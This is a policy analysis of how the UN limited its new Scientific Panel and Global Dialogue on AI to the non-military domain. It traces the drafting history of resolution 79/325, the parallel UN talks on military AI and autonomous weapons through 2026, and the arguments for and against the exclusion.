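# Leaving military AI out of the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance

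## How the UN separated civilian from military AI before 2025

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI), a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting on governance, and excluded military AI from the work of both. Member states wrote in the preamble of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), that the resolution and the activities of the two bodies are "limited to the non-military domain" and leave out AI for military purposes.

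Little of that wording was new. States had been dividing the UN's AI work into civilian and military parts since at least March 2024, and by the end of that year each had its own resolutions.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments or employers. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Once a year they issue a summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can set out the evidence on a question that governments face but can't recommend what governments should do. They may also issue thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

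The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the Panel, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff can't serve, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, discuss the Panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

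The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments and other stakeholders that lasts up to two days. It alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside an existing UN event. The Assembly chose the AI for Good summit in Geneva for 2026 and a forum on science and technology in New York for 2027. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, and two co-chairs write up the discussion. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, as input to a review during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference, so the review is states' first scheduled opportunity to reconsider the exclusion of military AI.

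The General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

This list would not have kept military AI out by itself. Human oversight, for example, is also close to the centre of the argument over autonomous weapons, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The resolution's numbered, operative paragraphs do not mention the military, so the exclusion depends entirely on one clause in the preamble, the part of a UN resolution that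 gives context.

### Two resolutions, one American and one Chinese

The Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, was already limited to non-military AI. The United States led it, and more than 120 other states backed it before the Assembly adopted it without a vote (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China was not among the 55 sponsors of the 11 March draft but had joined them by the time of adoption (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024).

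That draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets the limit through a definition. For the purpose of the resolution, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" refers to systems "in the non-military domain". This leaves an odd gap. One paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law, and it covers AI systems in general, without the three adjectives. On a literal reading nothing confines that paragraph to civilian systems. (This is probably an accident of drafting. A resolution about sustainable development was an unlikely place to restrict weapons.)

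China proposed the second resolution, 78/311, which was about helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. In the text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), states noted that the resolution "focuses on" cooperation outside the military domain and that it "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. This limit applies to the whole resolution, so it leaves no gap.

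The 2025 clause closely resembles the earlier one. It has the same two halves and opens with the same words, "bearing in mind that", but it replaces "focuses on" with "limited to". More importantly, it also covers the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so it applies every time the Panel's 40 scientists choose what to write about. A scope clause in a one-off resolution affects only how people read that resolution.

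Neither of the 2024 resolutions explains why it excludes military AI. One plausible reason is that the exclusion made agreement between rivals easier. ABC News reported that after the July adoption, China's ambassador praised the "positive role" of the United States but also attacked a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could agree on training courses and technical assistance, but they would presumably have found it much harder to agree on weapons. Each of the two leading AI powers put the exclusion into its own resolution and supported the other's, so it did not come from one side alone.

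### The Global Digital Compact

States decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Over successive drafts, the exclusion of military matters went from a detail to a condition on the entire agreement.

The May draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) does not limit its statement of goals or its passages on cybersecurity to the non-military domain. In the second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, the words "in the non-military domain" appear in three passages on cybersecurity and in one that acknowledges existing efforts to make AI safe. The paragraph that sets up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue has no such limit.

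Two weeks later, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, moved the phrase to paragraph 4, which describes the purpose of the whole Compact: the objectives, principles, commitments and actions that states undertake "in the non-military domain". The cybersecurity passages lost their separate qualifiers and the word "cybersecurity", and now dealt with the "safe, secure and resilient functioning" of digital systems. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, had been added to the list of the Compact's legal foundations in June. Rev 3 removed it, which fits a text that no longer applied to armed forces.

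The Assembly adopted the Chinese-led resolution on 1 July, between these two drafts. The drafts don't record who asked for which change, so it is unclear whether the negotiators carried over the resolution's approach.

Paragraph 4 of the final Compact kept the limit. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* reproduces the paragraph that creates the Panel and the Dialogue, which has no military clause of its own. So in 2024 the two bodies were civilian because the Compact was. The express exclusion came later, in the terms of reference, which the Compact left to be negotiated under two co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain.

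The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 outside experts from government, business and civil society, had also proposed new UN mechanisms for AI. It presented its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, as the Summit of the Future opened in September 2024. Palayer and Bruun (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, SIPRI's survey of 2024, that the Pact and the Compact build on the body's recommendations. The military limit can't have come from the final report, however, because the limit had been in the Compact's draft since July. The plan for a panel had been there since June at the latest.

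### Where states put military AI

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* addresses military AI in the Pact's chapter on peace and security rather than in the Compact. In Action 27, states decided to "advance with urgency" their talks on lethal autonomous weapons, aiming to develop an instrument of some kind, and to "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities of military AI more broadly.

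The second promise offers little compared with what civilian AI received in the same package. States created a scientific panel to assess civilian AI, but they named no body to assess military AI and set no date for doing so. The first promise also disappointed campaigners. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complained that the text had become much weaker over five revisions and blamed push-back from "a tiny minority of states", including Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

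Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. These talks began in 2013, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has led them in Geneva. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", which may or may not be legally binding. The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up a result. Bruun and colleagues note that some states prefer the General Assembly because it doesn't need consensus and because every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva.

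The GGE covers only part of military AI. States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, but people commonly describe it as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. That description excludes software that sifts surveillance data and proposes a target but leaves an officer to approve the strike, even though the software may shape the decision to kill. Specialists call such software a decision support system. Palayer and Bruun date the wider policy interest in these systems to 2023 and point to reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine.

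Most military AI is even less directly involved in firing weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes AI that helps commanders plan missions, analyses satellite images, predicts when equipment will fail, routes supply convoys and generates realistic opponents for training exercises. Governments listed similar uses in the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM (2024) summit, part of a series on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started outside the UN.

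In late 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea took this wider subject to the First Committee, the General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security. This led to resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), the first UN resolution on military AI as a whole. Its scope clause mirrors the civilian ones, stating that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". States also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which kept the exercise separate from the GGE's work. His report followed in June 2025.

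The Compact now covered civilian AI, the GGE autonomous weapons, and the First Committee the rest of military AI. Bruun and colleagues call the result "a clear separation" within the UN between military AI and the problems of civilian AI. States asked for governments' views on military AI and for contributions from the Red Cross, researchers, companies and campaigners, but they did not ask for a standing scientific assessment like the one the Compact planned for civilian AI.

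The voting also differed. The Assembly adopted both civilian resolutions without a vote. Palayer and Bruun report that 159 states voted for 79/239, Russia and North Korea voted against, and five abstained. Russia objected that the resolution would fragment existing processes such as the GGE, used unclear terms and reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Someone who favours the exclusion can take this as evidence that adding military AI to the Panel's remit would have broken the consensus behind it. A critic can answer that two votes against, with 159 in favour, is very small opposition. They disagree about how much unanimity matters for a new scientific body.

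### What "military domain" means

None of these texts defines the term on which the division depends. The UNIDIR study concludes that there is no single universal definition, because states give their armed forces different jobs. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort those jobs into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Armed conflict | International and non-international armed conflicts |
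| Other operations that require force | Counter-piracy, counter-terrorism, counter-insurgency |
| Support to national security | Border security, help for the police, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Military assistance | Disaster relief, peace operations, search and rescue |

The groups overlap, and the lower two include a lot of work that civilian agencies do in other countries. If the army guards the border in one state and a civilian police force guards it in the neighbouring state, the same surveillance software could be military in the first state and civilian in the second.

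The line between civilian and military AI also depends on whether the test is who uses a system or what it is for. Persi Paoli and colleagues go by the user, so they count an army's use of AI for recruitment, finance or procurement as part of the military domain, however ordinary the software. The second half of the 2025 clause, on AI "for military purposes", suggests a test of purpose, under which an army's payroll system looks civilian. Logistics is hard to classify under either test, since armed forces often adapt commercial software for it. Much AI technology is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The 2024 resolutions make this overlap harder to ignore, because the civilian and military ones all list the same stages in the life cycle of AI, starting from "pre-design", when nobody may yet know who the customers will be.

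Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that accepting the variety of definitions brings more states into the conversation. That seems right for a forum where governments exchange views. Accepting different definitions helps less with a clause that determines what a panel may write about, since somebody has to decide whether a given study of, say, drone navigation falls within the panel's scope.

The clause excludes military AI from the Panel's work but does not exclude broader security risks. A criminal who uses a commercial model to break into a hospital's network, or a terrorist who asks one for help with a pathogen, is on most readings outside the military domain. Palayer and Bruun treat such dangers as risks that civilian AI poses to international peace and security.

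## How the exclusion was written into the terms of reference, January to August 2025

States took eight months to turn one paragraph of the Global Digital Compact into terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue. The early drafts probably did not exclude military AI. The exclusion appeared in June, worded as a description of the Compact, and by 17 July it applied to all the work of both bodies.

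| Text | Date in 2025 | Wording on military AI | What the wording limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elements Paper | 28 February | None | Nothing |
| Zero draft | 19 March | None in the operative paragraphs, probably none in the preamble | Nothing |
| Rev1 | 15 May | Probably none | Nothing |
| Rev2 | 4 June | Actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" | The Compact |
| Rev3 | 24 June | "focuses on" the non-military domain, "does not touch" military development or use | The resolution |
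| Rev4 | 17 July | "limited to" the non-military domain, "do not refer to" AI for military purposes | The resolution and the activities of both bodies |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August | As in Rev4 | As in Rev4 |

### The drafts without a limit

The co-facilitators first published an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It gave the Panel a broad role, including "horizon scanning" and early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies, and did not mention the military. That omission is only weak evidence that nobody wanted to exclude military AI, because the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), told delegations in their covering letter that the paper contained only points of broad convergence and not everything that would go into the draft. Some government may already have asked for an exclusion, and others may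 have assumed one because the Compact was civilian.

The Group of 77 and China (G77), which negotiates for more than 130 developing countries, published its statements from these months. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 19 February proposed themes for the Panel such as AI for development, gaps in governance and the risks of emerging systems, but no military themes. On 14 March the G77 asked that both bodies keep their focus "in the area of sustainable development", which would have left little room for military AI without prohibiting the topic.

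The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reproduced all 23 operative paragraphs of the zero draft alongside its comments. None of these paragraphs limits the Panel or the Dialogue to civilian AI. The best evidence about the preamble is a letter of complaint, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), in which seven civil-society organisations and three individual signatories criticised the draft at length but did not object to any military limit. They also asked for both mandates to be anchored in international humanitarian law, among other bodies of law, which would have been an odd request if the draft had already excluded anything to do with war.

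It is a little less certain that Rev1 lacked the military limit. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a detailed summary from a civil-society project on digital governance, lists several new institutions but no military limit. On 17 June, after Rev2 came out, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital wrote that the resolution's "chapeau", or opening part, "now" limited the two bodies to non-military applications. The word "now" suggests that the limit was new in Rev2.

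### Three versions in six weeks

In the opening paragraph of Rev2, the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, states would have recalled that the Compact sets out actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The phrase comes from the Compact's own paragraph 4, and all it does is describe the Compact. A government that wanted the Panel to look at military AI could still have pointed out that the operative paragraphs asked for assessments of AI without any qualification. (It would have been a thin argument, since creating the Panel was one of the actions in the Compact.)

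Observers disagreed about how much Rev2 had changed. Global Partners Digital read the new phrase as a limit on the Panel and the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the explicit limit to non-military AI among the additions in Rev3. Digital Watch's reading fits Rev2's wording better, although Rev3 did add the limit that Global Partners Digital had seen in Rev2.

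Rev3 of the UN General Assembly draft resolution dropped the description of the Compact and added a scope clause. Under this clause, the resolution "focuses on" AI outside the military domain and does not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The clause is almost identical to one in the Chinese-led resolution 78/311 of July 2024. To avoid a new argument, UN negotiators often reuse wording that the Assembly has already accepted.

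However, the borrowed clause did not suit a resolution that would create two lasting bodies. Under Rev3, Panel members could have written a chapter on civilian drones, added a page on how armies adapt them, and still claimed a civilian focus.

Rev4, the UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, removed that option. Its clause covers "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as well as the resolution, and replaces "focuses on" with "limited to". It also replaces "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes with "do not refer to" such AI. Read literally, this last change is the harshest, because the Panel would be referring to AI for military purposes if it cited a battlefield study in a chapter about reliability. States probably meant "concern" rather than "mention", but a government could use the literal wording to object.

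Almost no one commented publicly on the change. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes edits as small as "shall contribute" becoming "will contribute" but does not mention the scope clause.

### The silence procedure

The co-facilitators had hoped to finish in June. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated Rev4 under a silence procedure, meaning that the text would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Delegations may have seen the new scope clause earlier in informal talks, but people outside government had no formal opportunity to comment on it. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that they had been invited to only two sessions in eight months, for a couple of hours each. The remaining consultations were closed.

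Rev4 did not pass unchanged. The official calendar, the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, ends with Rev4, but a list of negotiating documents on the blog *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) includes a Rev5 dated 1 August. The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft on 18 August. Presumably at least one government objected to Rev4 during the silence procedure, though no public document identifies it.

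The differences between Rev4 and the adopted text give some idea of what the late bargaining was about. States restored to paragraph 3 a limit of two Panel members per nationality and "due consideration" for government nominees, both of which Rev4 had dropped. They also weakened paragraph 8 by replacing negotiations on a declaration about AI governance with consultations on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this second change the most significant difference from Rev4.

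The only change to the scope clause during these weeks was from "this resolution" to "the present resolution". So the governments that reopened the text in July either did not mind the military limit or failed to change it. The first seems more likely, because no government complained about the limit when the Assembly adopted the resolution.

### How to read a limit that stands in the preamble

The UN General Assembly resolution excludes military AI only in its preamble, while the Assembly's decisions are in the operative paragraphs. The first operative paragraph asks the Panel to assess research on "the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", without specifying non-military AI. The exclusion is in the sentence of the preamble that recalls the Compact, after the words "bearing in mind that", so grammatically it is background to the Assembly's decisions.

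Because the limit appears in the preamble, one could argue that it is only guidance. On that view, a preamble can help interpret an operative paragraph but can't take away what the paragraph grants, and states that wanted a firm limit would have written it into paragraph 1. Others could argue that "artificial intelligence" in paragraph 1 already means civilian AI, because a preamble supplies the context for everything after it, as international lawyers accept for treaties.

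The stricter reading is more convincing. The clause names the Panel's activities and uses the word "limited", so it is hard to read as anything but an instruction, even though preambles often contain vague hopes that bind nobody. The drafting history also supports this reading, since states had two softer versions available and adopted the strictest one.

The placement does matter for enforcement. No paragraph assigns anyone to decide whether a topic is military, or sets out what happens if the Panel gets it wrong. The Panel's members therefore have to make the first judgement themselves, as do the Dialogue's co-chairs when they choose its topics. Governments can protest when the Panel's co-chairs report to the Assembly, and they can decline to continue the terms of reference at the review that begins in the 2027–28 session. Scientists who want the Panel to survive that review have a reason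 to avoid topics close to military ones, even if the text allows them.

The clause also joins the test of who uses a system ("non-military domain") to the test of what it is for ("for military purposes"), and the two can give different answers:

- An army hospital uses AI to diagnose skin disease. The setting is military, but the purpose is ordinary medicine.
- A civilian company sells software for analysing satellite images, and a defence ministry uses it to find targets. The developer and most of its customers are civilian, but this use has a military purpose.

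If a topic has to pass both tests, the Panel can discuss neither case. If the second half of the clause only explains the first, purpose is the only test and the Panel can discuss the army hospital. States did not indicate which reading they meant. Rev2 contained only the "domain" wording, and the "purposes" wording came with the clause borrowed from resolution 78/311, so the double test may be a by-product of copying.

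General-purpose models are harder to place because their developers don't train them for a particular customer. The Panel could surely consider research on how often such a model misidentifies objects in a photograph. But under either test, it could not use those findings to discuss what happens when an officer relies on the same model to pick a target.

### The statements of 26 August

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), nine delegations spoke afterwards, and only Russia's discussed the exclusion of military AI.

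Russia's representative pointed to the first paragraph of the preamble and said that the work of both bodies "should be strictly limited to the non-military domain". Russia added the word "strictly". The speech came after adoption and couldn't amend the resolution, but it put Russia's interpretation on record, and no later speaker disputed it. The representative's reason was that existing forums already dealt with the "key and the most relevant aspects" of military AI, including the GGE on LAWS and the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all member states that drafts recommendations on disarmament.

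Both of those forums work by consensus, so Russia can block a result in either. Russia did not mention the newer process that the Assembly had started under resolution 79/239, in which a majority can decide and Russia had been heavily outvoted. It had nevertheless made a submission to that process, writing that it attached great importance to military AI and wanted more discussion at "the relevant international venues". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Russia opposed two further resolutions on the subject in the First Committee that November. Russia seems to have cared about which forum would handle military AI at least as much as about avoiding duplicate work.

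The other speakers had different concerns:

- Costa Rica, for the co-facilitators, described the text as a careful balance between different positions and levels of ambition.
- The United Kingdom wanted Panel members chosen on merit, denied that the nationality limit entitled any country to a seat, and regretted that the costs were unclear.
- Iraq, for the G77 and China, stressed capacity-building and a meaningful part in nominations.
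- Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future.
- Denmark, for the European Union, emphasised scientific independence and the involvement of people outside government. It called the negotiations "tougher than expected" and was "not entirely satisfied" with the result, but did not explain why.
- The United States rejected "global governance", described the Panel as non-binding, and dissociated itself from references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.
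- Iran regretted that the text lacked several G77 proposals, including a plenary of governments to engage with the Panel.
- China welcomed the two bodies and promoted its own plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Governments use these speeches mainly to record reservations, so the silence of the other eight about the limit suggests that none of them had a strong objection, though it doesn't show that they supported it. The official press summary, the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, covers the G77 and EU speeches but omits Russia's, so its readers would not have learned that the limit existed.

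### The arguments for and against

Russia's argument about duplication is stronger for the Dialogue than for the Panel. Governments discuss policy with one another in both the Dialogue, where other stakeholders also take part, and the GGE. If diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in both places, they could repeat themselves or play one forum off against the other. Some of the civil-society groups that wanted a wider legal basis for the two bodies had a similar worry. In their April letter, ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories warned that the Dialogue's broad mandate risked overlapping with existing forums, although they did not have military ones particularly in mind.

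The Panel is different because its members summarise research and do not negotiate. Neither forum that Russia named has a standing group of independent scientists who publish a yearly assessment of military AI. A Panel chapter on the subject could have given the diplomats in Geneva a common set of facts to argue from. The duplication argument would apply to the Panel only if the GGE already got equivalent evidence some other way, and Russia did not try to show this in its speech.

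Two other arguments support the limit. No government made either on 26 August, so they are reconstructions of what a supporter might have said.

The first argument for the limit is that a fight over military AI might well have cost the resolution its consensus or delayed the Panel past its planned start. By the summer the resolution was in some trouble even without weapons in it. The G77 and China had declared in June that they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The silence procedure then failed to close the talks in July, and the United States and Argentina dissociated themselves from parts or all of the text in August. The argument's weakness is that the Assembly can vote, as it had on military AI eight months earlier. Supporters of the limit therefore have to hold that a scientific panel needs the cooperation of every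 major power, including Russia, which is plausible but hard to test.

The second argument is that secrecy would limit the Panel's evidence. The Panel synthesises existing research, but armed forces classify much of what they know about how their systems perform, and forty scientists from around the world could hardly expect access to it. They would have to rely on published studies, press reports and manufacturers' claims, and any government could dismiss their findings by hinting at better information that it would not share. This is a good reason to expect a chapter on military AI to be weaker than one on, say, AI in schools. But it does less to justify forbidding the chapter, because scientists can report how uncertain they are, and companies also keep a lot of information about civilian AI secret.

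On the other side, Global Partners Digital argued in June that the limit risked excluding "many dual-use AI systems that carry clear human rights implications". The organisation gave no examples, but a government might, for instance, buy the same face-recognition system for its police and its army. The people it misidentified would have the same grievance either way, yet the Panel could examine only the police version with confidence. A government might also describe a system as military to avoid scrutiny, though Global Partners Digital did not make this point.

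Defenders of the clause can argue that it excludes military uses, not dual-use technology as such, so police use of the same technology remains in scope. This only partly answers the objection, because it does not address systems that soldiers and civilian agencies operate jointly, or harms that researchers can see only by following one product from military to civilian use.

Even Global Partners Digital, which criticised the limit, did not make it a priority. Its article ended with three recommendations, on who selects the Panel, who takes part in the Dialogue, and links to UN human rights bodies. It did not ask states to delete the limit. The article was about Rev2, the mildest version, and came a month before Rev4 extended the limit to the activities of both bodies.

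The April request to anchor the two mandates in humanitarian law also failed. Those who made it evidently expected the Panel and the Dialogue to have something to do with war. The adopted resolution mentions human rights and calls for human oversight that "complies with international law", but it does not mention humanitarian law.

### Who proposed the clause

No public document names the state that proposed the limit. The closest source is a letter of 4 June in which Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained that they had built Rev2 from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" meant to settle disagreements, but did not say who had proposed any particular phrase.

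The other clues point to different states. Rev3 took its wording from a resolution that China had led, but more than 140 states had sponsored that resolution and any of them could have suggested reusing the wording. Russia was the only state to defend the limit from the floor, six weeks after its wording was final. The United States had kept military AI out of its own 2024 resolution because the Biden administration wanted to discuss it on a separate track, an official told Roll Call (2024), but a different administration was negotiating by 2025. All three governments had some reason to like the clause, so it is difficult to infer from motive alone which of them, if any, proposed it.

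## What the UN's military AI bodies have done, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Russia defended the exclusion by arguing that other forums, including the GGE on LAWS and the UN Disarmament Commission, already dealt with the most important aspects of military AI. The GGE reached the last year of its mandate without agreed rules on autonomous weapons, and states gave it until 2028 to continue its work. The Disarmament Commission held no formal meetings in 2026. Most of the UN's new discussion of military AI took place in a process that Russia had voted against.

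### Autonomous weapons

Despite the GGE's name, government delegations rather than independent experts negotiate the elements of the possible instrument. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the 128 states that have joined the CCW decide by consensus, though other governments and campaigners can attend.

The group met from 31 August to 4 September 2026, a few months before its mandate ran out. At the meeting, Stop Killer Robots made separate statements on the draft's paragraphs about "characterisation" and human control. Both are difficult because a small change in wording can bring many weapons under the rules or exclude them.

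Characterisation means describing which weapons the instrument would cover. A description limited to machines that choose and attack targets without any human involvement would cover hardly any weapon in service, while a broad one might cover missile defences that warships have carried for decades. To define human control, governments have to settle what a person must know and be able to do before a weapon fires. They might require an officer to approve each target, or only to set the area and hours in which a drone may attack anything that looks like a tank.

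The CCW's members also discussed whether the rules should be binding at a Review Conference in Geneva that opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

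Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Russia's objections were mainly procedural. It objected to the agenda on the first day, and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. The other delegations negotiated informally instead.

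At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November they announced a deal. States will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and a report from governmental experts is due in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the text neither mentions binding rules nor excludes them. A Brazilian diplomat said that countries that wanted binding rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

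Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but said one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots, also quoted by ABC News, complained of a "watered-down mandate". On paper the experts moved forward, since elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating elements of one. But the deal does not settle the question that divided the conference, and the consensus rule will presumably still apply in 2028.

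Opponents of rules are much weaker in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In late 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution urging CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", while six voted against and seven abstained, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the six. Support was almost unchanged in autumn 2026, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

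Such a majority could start treaty negotiations outside the CCW, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The best argument for consensus is therefore that rules the main producers of autonomous weapons reject might have little effect on those weapons. This argument is weaker because the producers have not used the CCW to negotiate rules they could accept. In November, Russia spent the week preventing formal negotiations.

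### Resolution 80/58 and the votes against it

The Assembly had started by requesting views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025, A/80/78, draws on submissions from governments and others, and adds his own observations and conclusions. It covers opportunities and challenges, proposals for norms, possible next steps, and how AI interacts with other technologies, including cyber tools, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. Its scope is broader than that of the GGE's discussions. However, a compilation of what governments chose to submit differs from an assessment of the evidence, because a government is unlikely to volunteer how often its own systems fail.

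The Netherlands and South Korea then proposed a follow-up, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Eight more states voted in favour than had done so for resolution 79/239 a year earlier, and three more voted against. Klare notes that the United States had supported the 2024 resolution.

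The main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, with no power to decide anything. The UN Secretariat put the cost at about $78,000, most of it for interpretation and documents. The Dutch representative described a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. Only three states voted against the paragraph that created the exchanges when the First Committee voted on it separately, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

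Russia and the United States gave their reasons when the First Committee voted on 6 November, and an automatic transcript records them (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The US representative said that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI, and that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The United States also denied that human rights law was relevant to the topic, but it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN.

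Russia had a longer list of complaints:

- The text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on "responsible use", a concept that humanitarian law does not contain and that states had not agreed on.
- It gave prominence to meetings that were not open to everyone, above all the REAIM summits.
- It exaggerated the risks. In Russia's view, AI can make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation.
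- It applied human rights law to military AI and gave a role to companies, academics and campaigners.
- It left unclear how the Geneva exchanges would work, including the status of any final report.

Russia also thought the exchanges had "questionable added value", because the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. It warned that they might turn out like the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons, where it said a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions.

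Some of these objections had support among states that voted yes. Mexico disliked the repeated use of "responsible" before governments had agreed what it meant, and criticised the recognition given to talks among like-minded countries. India abstained on the paragraphs about human rights law because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. But Egypt wanted the text to be tougher on risks, which is the opposite of what Russia wanted, and Mexico and Egypt both wanted clearer language on human control. (It would have been hard to satisfy all of them.)

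### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes them as the second stage of the process that began with resolution 79/239. The agenda from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has 13 sessions (*Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Three covered the life cycle of a military system, from design and testing through use in combat to sale and decommissioning. Others dealt with AI combined with other technologies, help for countries with less capacity, proposals for norms, and next steps.

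In the session on terminology, UNODA asked delegates, "What is the 'military domain'?" Ten months earlier, states had limited the Panel and the Dialogue to matters outside that domain without defining it. UNODA's agenda also asked how civilian AI models might affect cybersecurity. The organisers of this meeting on military AI evidently felt free to ask about civilian systems that mattered for security, but the Panel does not have the same freedom to examine military systems.

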